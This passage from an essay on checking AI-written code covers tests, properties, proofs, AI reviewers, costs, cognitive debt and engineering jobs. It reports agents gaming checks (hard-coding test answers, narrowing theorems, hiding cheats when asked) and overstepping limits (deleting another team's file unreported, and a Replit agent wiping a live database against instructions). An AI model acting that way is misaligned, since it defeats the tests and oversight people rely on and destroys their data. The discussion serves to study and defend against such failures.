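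Making approval slightly harder may help. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes "cognitive forcing functions", which make people justify a decision before they accept an AI's suggestion. Experiments on AI-assisted decisions have found that these reduce over-reliance. The shop could add a question to its review form about what happens to the remainder, which nobody can answer without looking. This fits tentative evidence from the zic-zac-zoe experiment that people who review piece by piece understand more. But if the question is the same every time, reviewers will soon paste in the same answer.

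### Tests

A test shows only that code gives the right answer for the inputs somebody chose, so its value depends on that choice. If a function that splits a number into shares mishandles remainders, a test that splits 100 by 4 and expects four shares of 25 will still pass, but a test that splits 100 by 3 will fail and reveal the fault.

Agents, like people, tend to overlook the same cases in their tests as in their code, and asking for more tests doesn't solve this. Bhati describes a study by Chen and colleagues of tests that agents wrote while trying to fix real programs. The agents wrote about as many tests when they failed as when they succeeded, and prompting them to write more didn't significantly change the results. Many of the tests only displayed values without checking them against the correct answer.

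Meta got better results by filtering AI-generated tests. Of the test cases its system generated for Instagram, 75% could run, 57% passed reliably and 25% covered code that no existing test did. The system recommended only tests that met criteria like these, and engineers in company-wide trials accepted 73% of its recommendations.

Tests written by people can be wrong too. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models had not consistently solved in a well-known coding benchmark, and found serious problems with the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them.

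An engineer can check tests by breaking the code on purpose. If they replace a correct splitting function with plain division and every test still passes, the tests are too weak. Doing this well takes a sense of which mistakes are likely.

### Properties

In property-based testing, the engineer writes a rule that every answer must obey, and a program checks the code against it on hundreds of generated inputs, so the engineer no longer has to think of the awkward case. For code that splits a sum into instalments, the first rule is that the parts add up to the original sum. Plain division breaks this rule whenever there is a remainder. With three instalments, that happens for two sums out of three. The chance that ten random sums are all multiples of three is about 1 in 59,000, so the tool finds the fault almost immediately.

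The rule still allows a split of 98, 1 and 1. An engineer who sees this might add that no two parts may differ by more than one cent, which excludes that split but still leaves more than one answer.

| Answer for 100 cents in three parts | Adds up | Adds up, and parts differ by at most one | Both, and parts never increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33, 33, 33 | No | No | No |
| 98, 1, 1 | Yes | No | No |
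| 33, 33, 34 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 34, 33, 33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two rules fix the amounts completely. If the parts differ by at most one, each must be either q or q + 1, and if r of the n parts are the larger size, the total is nq + r. So q is the result of dividing the total by n, and r is the remainder. Only the order remains open, and the number of possible orders is

n! / (r! (n − r)!)

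When 100 cents is split into three parts, 3 answers obey both rules, because the extra cent can go in any part, as in 33, 34, 33. With twelve parts, the quotient q is 8, the remainder r is 4, and 495 answers obey both rules.

Programming skill can't determine which instalment should include the odd cent, so someone has to know which requirement applies, or know to ask. The accounts department may want the cent in the first instalment if the customer pays that at the checkout, but it has to go in the last one if the credit agreement states that the final payment settles the balance.

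Properties can also catch mistakes whose cause nobody foresaw. For example, the rule that no customer ever pays more than the price of the goods they kept would expose both a nightly program that charges people twice after a crash and a refund that doesn't cancel later instalments. But random inputs seldom trigger rare faults. If a fault affects one input in a million, a hundred random trials have about one chance in 10,000 of finding it.

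### Types and static analysis

Some tools, such as type checkers, examine code without running it. A type system makes the programmer declare what kind of value each piece of data is. If the function must return whole numbers of cents, the type checker rejects code that returns 33.33, and separate types for cents and dollars stop anyone from passing one where the function expects the other. In most languages, though, types can't express that the parts must add up to the total, so the checker accepts plain division even when they don't.

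Static analysis searches code for known kinds of mistake. It might warn that the splitting function will crash if somebody asks for zero instalments. It would not flag the missing cent, because programmers often drop remainders on purpose.

These tools are most useful for security, where many faults follow known patterns. In an injection attack, someone types a database command into a form, such as the shop's discount-code box, and a poorly written program runs it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 36% of people with an AI assistant wrote code open to such an attack, compared with 7% of people without one. That assistant was several generations older than today's agents. The same review cites a later test in which attacks succeeded on about half of the AI-written programs that did their job correctly. The best model in that test, OpenAI's o1,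 is also old now. It will probably remain true, though, that a program can pass every test of its intended functions and still have security faults.

According to Bhati, GitHub extended its automatic security checks in 2026 to cover code from other companies' agents. The checks look for known weaknesses, unsafe outside libraries and exposed passwords before anyone reviews the change. GitHub credits the earlier version, which checked code from its own agent, with preventing hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities, but does not say how many the checks missed.

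### Proof

A proof covers every input at once. For the instalments, it takes one line. Let the function divide the total by n to get q and the remainder r, then return r parts of q + 1 followed by n − r parts of q. The sum is

r(q + 1) + (n − r)q = nq + r = total

which holds for any total and any positive n, including the one input in a million. The parts differ by at most one, because only two sizes occur, and the larger ones come first.

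This proof covers only the method, so a programmer could still make a mistake in the code. Formal verification addresses this by proving statements about the code itself, with a computer checking every step. In Lean, an open-source language that Leonardo de Moura created, people can write the program and the proof together. A small program called the kernel, which has several independent versions, checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

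Writing proofs about software used to take so much work that engineers formally verified only a few critical systems. De Moura thinks AI has changed that, and his best example is zlib, a widely used compression library. His colleague Kim Morrison had Claude convert it from C to Lean with little human guidance. The Lean version passed the library's existing tests, and Claude then proved that compressing any data and decompressing the result gives back the original. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes a second project, in which ten agents built a small programming language over a weekend, with 52 fully proved theorems about it. De Moura wrote none of the code. He has an obvious interest in Lean's success, but anyone can check the proofs with a Lean kernel.

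Proof also reduces how much people have to read. The zlib project's proof is 32,000 lines long, according to a conference talk reported by AI Engineer (2026). Reading it would take about 69 hours at the speed above, but people need to read only the four-line theorem and understand the terms it uses.

Those four lines deserve more care than any others. The first version of the theorem applied only to data smaller than one gibibyte (about a billion bytes). Claude added this limit because it made the proof easier to complete, but someone asking for the data back unchanged would not have thought to mention one. Lean (2026) shows a later version in which the user of the library sets the limit. A more basic gap is that the theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller. A program that "compressed" data by doing nothing to it would satisfy the theorem, just as 98, 1, 1 satisfies the rule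 that the parts add up. The existing tests filled this gap.

Experts also make such mistakes. De Moura describes a team that tried to verify Rabia, a method for getting several computers to agree, and found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification that two other tools had not exposed. Roychoudhury and colleagues therefore expect the difficulty to move from proving that code is correct to writing the right specification.

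De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For the instalments, the program could deal out the cents one at a time into n piles. It is easy to see that this loses no cents and keeps the piles as equal as possible, and for 100 cents in three piles it gives 34, 33, 33. An agent could then write a fast version and prove that it always gives the same answer as the slow one. Dealing also gives any leftover cents to the earliest instalments, so an engineer who picked this specification for its simplicity would have made that business decision without noticing.

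Proof works best when the requirement is stable and somebody can state it exactly. Data compression has a published standard, whereas the requirements for the shop's instalments depend on a credit agreement, a payment company's interface and the sales department's plans for next year. De Moura accepts that the question of who decides what "correct" means is not purely technical, but thinks formal specifications at least make the answer visible.

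### A second AI as reviewer

Companies that can't read all their code often have another model review it. This would work well if the two models made mistakes independently. Suppose an agent leaves a fault in 10% of its changes and the reviewer misses 20% of faults. With independent mistakes, 2% of changes would go out with a fault, but if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the agent, all 10% would.

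*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) tested this by planting faults in short functions. Claude found all five textbook mistakes, such as a mishandled leap year, in every run. Five other faults were wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade. Claude always found three of these, found a fourth in four runs out of five, and never found the last, an error in how bond traders estimate interest rates between two dates. A third experiment tested four AI reviewers, two of them based on Anthropic's models, on five more trade conventions. They found the fault in 57 of 100 runs.

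Using a model from another company to review code helps, but only when that model gets the relevant convention right. One function had swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Claude approved the code in all five runs and gave the swapped figures as the official rule, while Google's Gemini caught the error every time. All four reviewers missed a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis.

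Scenarios that Zietsman wrote in advance, each with a starting situation, an action and the required result, caught every fault. The comparison is weak, because Zietsman knew where the faults were when writing the scenarios. The experiments are also tiny, but they predict fairly well what would happen at the shop. A second AI would very probably notice the missing cent, and would have no basis for flagging a split of 33, 33, 34 if the shop's credit agreement required 34, 33, 33. Giving it the agreement might fix that.

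AI reviewers can also be too strict. According to Zietsman, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct code for breaking requirements it actually meets, especially when the prompt asks them to reason in more steps. Each false alarm takes up an engineer's time.

AI review may not save people much work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers given an AI's review found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and took just as long. It also cites a study of 4,335 proposed changes at one company, where developers acted on many of the AI's comments but changes took longer to complete on average.

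### Agents that cheat

All these checks are less reliable when an agent tries to pass them without doing the task, as some agents do. If the shop's tests include splitting 100 three ways, an agent can add a line that returns 34, 33, 33 for exactly that input and leave the plain division in place for every other input. De Moura reports that Anthropic's compiler similarly contained fixed values to satisfy its tests.

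The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts it as cheating when a model takes a shortcut to its goal that is out of scope or against the rules, whether or not it means to deceive. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest figure, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space deleted a large file that another team was using and never reported it.

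The individual figures are uncertain. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, and Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But no plausible error could account for the gap between the best and worst models, so an engineer can avoid most cheating by choosing the right agent. Even low rates add up over a working week. If an agent cheated on 0.8% of ordinary tasks, the chance of at least one cheat in 20 tasks would be 15%, and at 4.1% it would be 57%.

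Cheating also depends on what the agents are told and what they see. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A team that keeps a shared record of its agents' attempts, which is otherwise good practice, may therefore spread the cheats it catches.

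Asking an agent whether it cheated is not very useful. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it. People and AI judges can also miss cheating when they look for it. This is one reason *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in its tasks, so that a program can record whenever an agent uses one.

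Nobody knows how often AI agents go wrong in ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents, including 45 about tampering with tests and 622 about destructive actions. The complaints are unverified and were sorted by a language model, and there is no count of the tasks that went well.

Hidden tests, which StrongDM's team uses, and generated inputs both make cheating harder, because an agent can't hard-code answers to sums it hasn't seen. Proof is stronger still, but an agent that can't prove a theorem may be able to change it. For example, it could narrow the theorem to totals that n divides exactly, and a computer would then certify that the parts add up under plain division. The engineer has to write the theorem, or at least read the final version, and make sure the agent can't edit it afterwards.

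### After release

Monitoring a running program catches problems that earlier checks missed. *Agentic Programming* describes test results and other automatic signals as "sensors" around the model, and presents building them as something that is becoming a central part of an engineer's job.

A nightly job could check that the scheduled instalments for each order add up to its price. It would find the missing cent on the first day. It would not catch a split of 98, 1 and 1, though customers would soon complain about that, and it could never detect an odd cent added to the wrong instalment.

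Releasing a change to 1% of customers limits the damage from a fault but also makes the fault harder to detect. Suppose the shop takes 10,000 instalment orders a day and a fault affects one order in 1,000. The trial group places 100 orders a day, so there is a 90% chance that no faulty order appears on the first day and a 37% chance that none appears in ten days. A short trial will also miss faults that take time to develop, like the second charge after a refund. Monitoring also needs somebody who understands the system well enough to interpret an alarm.

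### What checking costs

The more code agents write, the larger the share of the work that goes into checking. Bhati reports that engineers at Google spend about 60 minutes of active work on each change they write between sending it for review and submitting it. He also cites a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in which autonomous agents raised the number of saved changes by 180% but releases by only 30%. At an hour per change, an engineer who went from five changes a week to 14, a 180% increase, would spend 14 hours a week on this work instead of five. The figures come from different companies, and nobody has shown that review alone holds releases back, but they may explain why faster writing brings only modest gains.

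Checking by AI costs money too. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that when a model checked each of its own steps, a task cost 3.0 to 3.9 times as much as without checks. Using a small separate model for the checks reduced this to 2.1 to 2.3 times. Checking only selected steps cost about as much as not checking at all, provided the checks were few or saved the agent enough wasted work.

A company that counts only money will check a change when

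p × d × L > C

where p is the chance that the change has a fault, d the chance that the check finds it, L the loss if it gets out, and C the cost of the check. Take an hour's review at $100 that finds 80% of faults. If 5% of changes have a fault, the review pays for itself when a fault would cost more than $2,500. If better agents reduce the share to 1%, the threshold rises to $12,500, and the company will stop reviewing many changes it used to review.

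*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this pressure will grow because producing work with AI is quickly getting cheaper, while the cost of checking it depends on scarce experts and on how long errors take to show. It predicts that companies will release unchecked work and let hidden risks accumulate. Bhati proposes matching the checks to the risk, so that a change to the payment code gets static analysis, independent tests, review by the code's owner and a gradual release, while a corrected typo in the help pages gets almost no checking. This is sensible, but the formula counts only faults. Review is also one of the few ways left for engineers to learn about a system that agents are changing, so a company that skips it also loses that chance to learn.

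### What a checker has to know

With these methods, engineers need less skill in writing functions and more in specifying what counts as a right answer. Roychoudhury and colleagues think that future engineers need not become experts in formal proof, since AI will do most of the proving and draft many of the specifications. They expect engineers to need to judge whether a specification captures what people want, and to work out what is wrong when the tests, the specification and the code disagree. Engineers will also need to know fields such as finance or healthcare, where correctness depends as much on knowledge of the field as on programming. These conclusions come from discussions among people who mostly work on making AI-written code trustworthy, which may explain why they rate verification highly. But Zietsman's experiments, though small, support the point about knowledge of the field,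 which AI reviewers most often lacked.

Programming knowledge still matters, in a different form. Someone had to suspect that dividing 100 by 3 would behave differently from dividing it by 4, or that 98, 1, 1 would satisfy the first rule. Engineers have usually learned to suspect such things by writing code that failed, and there is no good evidence yet on whether people can learn this only by checking code.

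How far an engineer can answer for unread code therefore depends on the code. An engineer who had settled the order with the accounts department, written the three rules and seen a computer check the proof could vouch for the splitting function without reading it. They would have better reason to trust it than most programmers have to trust code they wrote themselves. Nobody has such a complete list of rules for the whole checkout, so an engineer has to rely on several partial checks and know the system well enough to see what they leave out.

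## What happens to software that nobody fully understands

A team can keep releasing software for months after it has stopped understanding its system well, because its existing checks keep passing. Critics and defenders of coding agents mostly agree that this happens but disagree about whether it harms the software.

### Three kinds of debt

In February 2026 Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, described a student team from an entrepreneurship course she had taught, in which teams built products over a semester and released features quickly. By week seven or eight, the team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code. But when Storey met them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. She concluded that cognitive debt had paralysed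 them.

One team is weak evidence. Storey acknowledges that the code might also have been messy, and she doesn't say how much of it AI had written. Student projects also stalled mid-semester long before there were agents.

A month later Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, separated three problems that teams tend to lump together.

| Debt | Where it lies | What it makes hard | Example from the online shop |
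|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | In the code | Changing the system | The checkout and the refund code each split sums in their own way |
| Cognitive | In people | Predicting what a change will do | Nobody remembers which parts of the system read the payment schedule |
| Intent | In missing or outdated documents and tests | Knowing what the system is for | Nobody wrote down that the accounts department counts payments |

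The debts make one another worse. A newcomer who can't find out why the payment schedule exists will misunderstand the system and then write worse code. Storey thinks AI may reduce technical debt, since agents can tidy code and write tests, while the other two grow faster. If so, a codebase could look healthy while its team struggled to understand it, and studies that measure only code would miss part of the harm.

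### Complexity and speed after teams adopt AI

The best-known study of code was carried out at Carnegie Mellon University. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 similar projects that did not adopt it. From each project's own past and the trend among projects without Cursor, they predicted what would have happened to the adopters anyway. The estimated effect is the average gap between what happened and the prediction. They worked in logarithms, so a gap of g means a change of

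100 × (e^g − 1) per cent

Code complexity rose by about 42% (g = 0.348), and warnings from a program that scans for likely faults rose by 30%. Both increases lasted. Projects also added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but that gain in speed was gone after two months.

The complexity score adds up hard-to-follow structures, such as nested conditions, over the whole program, so a bigger program scores higher. Once He and colleagues allowed for size, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings and raised complexity by only about 9%. The projects mainly had more code, though it was also slightly more tangled. This is reassuring about how the agent writes code, but less so about how well a team understands it, because the team has to understand all the code it owns. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), a study of 151 Java projects, similarly warns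 that averages per line can mislead when AI makes a system grow.

It is tempting to conclude that complexity killed the speed gain. On He and colleagues' estimates, the number of lines a project adds next month is proportional to

complexity^(−0.718)

A 42% rise in complexity would therefore cut output by about 22%. Complexity would have had to more than quadruple to cancel the whole gain from Cursor. He and colleagues suspect that many developers grew frustrated with the tool and stopped using it.

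Cursor's agent of that period was primitive by present standards, but the pattern has persisted. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that agents sped up only projects that were new to AI, while complexity and warnings rose in all projects. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared about 500 open-source projects that had adopted agents, based on whether they kept written instructions for AI in the codebase, such as coding conventions. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose by 53% without such instructions and by 27% with them.

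In Storey's terms, the instructions reduce intent debt. But teams that write instructions are probably more careful in other ways, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis. In a separate sample of company projects, they found that teams never modified 73.8% of the instruction files after adding them, so many will probably go out of date, as agents' own notes can.

### What happens to agents' code later

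Complexity matters only if it leads to faults or extra work. To check for both, Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked every line added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. At any given age, agents' lines were 1.11 times as likely as people's to be changed or removed, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% interval 0.85 to 1.45). But they were 1.49 times as likely to be changed by a bug fix (1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Agents' changes also triggered 1.5 times as many severe security warnings per line as people's.

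The burden varied greatly between projects. Xia and Miller tested six project characteristics, and only the share of changes merged without review was clearly associated with it. For every additional ten percentage points of unreviewed merges, agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance relative to people's. Unreviewed merges are the closest these studies come to a measure of understanding, and the association is in the direction Storey would expect, though the six characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation.

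Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found a more favourable result after following changes by five agents and by people for 90 days. Projects reversed 11.5% of people's changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, an agent designed to work alone. The other three agents were close to the human rate. Kraishan concludes that the feared debt did not appear in that period. Projects may have given agents the easier tasks, though, and 90 days is short compared with the ten years Naur's compiler took to decay.

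Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, show that such verdicts depend heavily on method. They ran 88 versions of the analysis on the same 854,139 lines. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub's Copilot, lasted longer than human code in most comparisons that found a difference. For Devin, human code lasted longer in 15 of 22 versions when they treated every line as independent, but in only three when they allowed for the fact that one commit often changes many lines of a project. They also repeated Xia and Miller's design on their own data, and whether they found an excess of corrections depended on how they decided which changes were corrections. The 49% figure is therefore less certain than its interval suggests.

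Code survival is an ambiguous measure. A line may last because it works or because nobody dares to change it, and Storey counts reluctance to make changes as a sign of cognitive debt.

### Handing the code to somebody else

Experiments can test more directly whether AI leaves behind code that is hard to work on. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) recruited 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. New participants were then randomly assigned one of the resulting versions and had to extend it without AI. They took about as long, and wrote code of about the same quality, whether or not the earlier developer had used AI.

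This is good evidence that AI assistance, as it was in late 2024, did not make code harder to read for someone new to it. We can learn little from it about cognitive debt, because everybody in the second round was new to the code. Storey describes a problem for teams that should know their own system and don't. To measure it, Borg and colleagues would have had to ask the original developers to return and extend their own work.

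The next developer to change a piece of code is now often an agent. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed working functions from existing programs and had agents rewrite them. They kept only the versions that passed the old tests, then gave an agent a further task that built on either the human original or the agent's version. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and test set, the agent did worse on agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The usual measures of complexity mostly failed to predict where this would happen. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors, and an engineer skimming a change would easily miss them.

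*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer sequence, in which agents made three changes in a row to real Python projects. It compared each later change with the same agent's attempt on the developers' own code. Agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work. Almost all of this gap came from the two-thirds of cases where the inherited code already failed earlier tests. Where the inherited code passed every test, the disadvantage disappeared (+2.7 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1).

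The two results conflict, since Patel and colleagues also started from code that passed its tests. Program size may explain the difference. Half of Pan and colleagues' projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines, whereas Patel and colleagues found the largest gap in professional codebases and changes across several files. Good tests seem to be enough to keep a small program healthy when agents work on it, but may not be enough for a large one. Both experiments used models that are now old, and neither had people take over the agents' code.

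### Outages and the rules that follow

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 people for its *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025). AI adoption was now associated with faster delivery, but still with more instability, meaning releases that fail or need rework. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) notes that the link with speed had been negative a year earlier. The DORA report describes AI as an amplifier of an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. Respondents judged their own organisations, and a survey of this kind can't show that AI caused the failures.

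It is hard to tell from an individual outage whether AI was to blame. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's DynamoDB database service spread through its cloud. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) notes that Amazon attributed the fault to a defect in its automated management of network addresses, in which two processes interfered with each other, and not to AI-written code. In November 2026, seven large organisations, including Microsoft, had major outages within five days. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with its outage, according to *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026).

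A smaller but clearer case of an agent doing damage occurred in July 2025, when an agent made by Replit, whose tools build software from prompts, deleted the live database of a project belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged this publicly, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. This separation would have prevented the loss even if nobody had read the code, because it limits what an agent can reach, but it doesn't help with a program whose behaviour no one can predict.

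Rules meant to ensure that engineers understand their software come mostly from practitioners. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, mainly engineers' articles. Some propose that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before release. One describes an agent that quizzes developers and blocks their changes until they can explain them. Another recommends especially firm human control over payments, authentication, data deletion and database migrations. The sources also report that debugging is slower and that engineers avoid parts of a system they no longer trust. Many of the sources were responding to Storey, so they are not 76 independent reports, and nobody has tested whether the rules work.

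Some of Storey's readers think all this is just good engineering that disciplined teams would do anyway. Storey agrees in principle, but thinks AI makes it so easy to add to a system that even disciplined teams have to hold themselves back. What employers reward therefore matters. Amazon, where some engineers had complained of pressure to use AI, revised its guidelines for engineers in October 2026. Terkowitz (2026) explains in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that the outcome counts most, whichever tools an engineer uses.

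### The incidents left for people

When a live system fails, responders traditionally look up who last changed the broken part and ask that person for help. Sylvain Kalache, who works at the incident-response company Rootly, argues in Maestro's podcast episode *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026) that this no longer works well, because that person may have prompted an assistant to write the code and not know it.

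Companies increasingly have AI investigate the failure as well. Great Circle (2026), a consultancy, says that engineers who used to troubleshoot a service every week then notice less, because their picture of the system may be six months old by the time a fault occurs that the AI cannot resolve. If they rely on AI summaries during the emergency, they have little to check those summaries against. The news site InfoQ (2026) reports the same worry as the Leftover Principle, which applies Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to software failures.

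The argument is plausible, but so far it rests on reasoning, not measurements. It also leaves out the time AI saves. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year, of which 80 are routine and take half an hour each, and 20 are hard and take four hours each, for a total of 120 hours of disruption. If AI resolves each routine incident in five minutes, those take under seven hours in total. Engineers could then take 40% longer on the hard incidents and the company would still have slightly less disruption overall. It could be worse off even so, because long outages often do disproportionate damage.

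Some of Tavantzis and colleagues' sources suggest watching the average time to recovery for signs of cognitive debt, but that average can mislead. In this example, the average for incidents that people handle rises from 1.2 hours to four as soon as AI takes the easy ones, even if nobody has forgotten anything. The company would have to compare recovery times for hard incidents only.

### Old systems that nobody understood

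Defenders of agents can reply that nobody fully understood large systems before agents either. Storey concedes most of this. She cites research from 1988 showing that no single developer understands all of a large system, and asks only that a team share enough knowledge to change it safely. Woodruff's account of the Microsoft outage also supports the reply. In July 2026 the company released a fix for the servers in front of its office software. The fix contained a fault that froze the servers under a certain kind of load, and nobody noticed it for more than three months. Woodruff, however, argues that if the old process let this fault through, a process with less human review will let through more.

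Agents can also explain code on request, which the engineers who wrote an old system can't do once they have left. That probably makes an unfamiliar system much less frightening. But, as with the shop's payment schedule, agents can explain what code does more reliably than why it is there. Storey also worries that teams will generate documentation and mistake it for understanding. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents her alternative, a prototype for guided paths through a system that link users' needs, design decisions, code and tests. AI suggests stops and looks for outdated ones, while people decide what matters and write the story.

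The most radical reply is that nobody needs to understand code that is easy to replace. Naur preferred rewriting a dead program to reviving it, and Storey suggests having an agent reimplement a feature to regain understanding. Replacing code works well for a small part with an exact specification, such as the shop's function for splitting a price. If that function has a bug, an agent can write another in minutes and the old tests will check it.

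Treating code as disposable works less well once other things depend on the details of the old version's behaviour. Suppose the first function split 100 cents into 34, 33 and 33, and its replacement splits them into 33, 33 and 34. Both add up, and both would pass a test that allowed either order. But a customer who paid 34 cents before the switch would then be charged 33 and 34, and so pay 101 in total. To replace the function safely, somebody (or some agent) has to know that half-paid orders exist and that they rely on the order of the instalments. A team can treat parts of a system as disposable only as long as it understands how they connect.

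### A comparison over two years

None of these studies varied how well a team understood its software while holding the AI tools constant. A group of companies could do so by choosing 100 components of similar size and letting engineers use the same agents on all of them. For a random half, an engineer would have to explain every change to a colleague, without an agent's help, before releasing it. Changes to the other half would only need to pass automatic checks. After two years, every component would need a change that nobody had planned. Either its own team or a team new to the component, chosen at random, would make that change, again with agents.

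If the teams that had explained their changes beat the strangers by a wide margin, and the other teams didn't, human understanding would be worth maintaining even when agents can explain code. If no team beat the strangers, knowing the system would have given the teams no advantage. If the strangers also did better on the explained components than on the others, the explaining would have improved the code or its documents, and that benefit would no longer depend on anyone's memory.

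The companies should count the hours spent on explaining, and should track failed releases throughout. To detect a fall in failures from 5% of changes to 4%, the formula used earlier for faults gives

n = 16 × 0.045 × 0.955 / 0.01² ≈ 6,900

changes in each half. That is about 138 per component, or four every three weeks, and somewhat more because changes to one component resemble each other.

Even this study would miss the worst cases. If one change in 10,000 causes a disaster, the expected number in each half of the study would be less than one. Only records from the whole industry could show whether lost understanding makes disasters more common. To provide them, companies' public outage reports would need to state who or what wrote the change that failed, and whether anyone on the team could have explained it just before the outage.

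## Whether expertise is worth more or less, and how beginners acquire it

A company that wants an engineer who can explain why a code change failed has to pay for that understanding, unless an AI agent can supply it for less. It also needs beginners to learn the same thing somewhere. Pay data, hiring records and timed trials give some evidence about what this understanding is worth and how beginners acquire it.

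### Which part of a job the machine takes

In 1980, American accounting clerks and inventory clerks both spent much of their time on routine work that computers later took over. David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT show in *Expertise* (2025) that the two jobs then went in opposite directions.

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Typical hourly pay, 1980 | Typical hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
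| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

(Pay is adjusted for inflation.)

Autor and Thompson conclude that automating the simple parts of a job makes the remaining work more expert, so pay rises and fewer people qualify, while automating the expert parts opens the job to more people and pushes pay down. Software took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with reconciling accounts and solving problems, which fewer people could do. It also took over inventory clerks' price calculations and record-keeping, which had needed some training, and left them with counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do.

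Their model assumes that a worker can do any task at or below their own level of expertise but none above it, and that each worker has to do all the tasks in the job that machines don't. Professionals file their own travel receipts, for example, because only the traveller knows what each expense was for. Autor and Thompson assume that splitting such jobs up, which Braverman expected employers to do, is often impractical, as it proved with programming in the 1970s.

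Autor and Thompson tested the model by rating tasks on how rare and specialised the words in their descriptions were, and followed 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18%. Separately, occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink. Autor and Thompson accept that accounting clerks may have become scarcer for another reason, which is that companies needed fewer of them once each clerk could do more.

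### Whether writing code was the expert part

The same task can be expert work in one job and a chore in another. Proofreading, for example, is a side task for a professor but the work an editorial assistant is hired to do. *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), a later essay by Autor and Thompson, applies this idea to software. Senior engineers hand AI the simple parts of their job (boilerplate, syntax and routine debugging), so they should become more productive and better paid. For juniors, writing code that worked was the expert part, so Autor and Thompson expect entry-level pay to fall. They also think more people may enter the field who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills.

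Automation's effect on the value of expertise can change as machines improve. At Amazon's warehouses, inventory systems first took away most of the thinking, and robots may now take away the lifting and carrying, which would leave fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs. Software could go the other way if agents learn to design systems as well as they write functions, because senior engineers would lose what now makes them scarce. Autor and Thompson mention chess, where teams of a person and a computer briefly beat either alone.

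None of this settles how many engineers companies will want, which also depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. Suppose engineers need only a fraction *a* of the time they used to need for a given amount of software, and the price falls in proportion. The number of engineers then changes by a factor of

a^(1 − ε)

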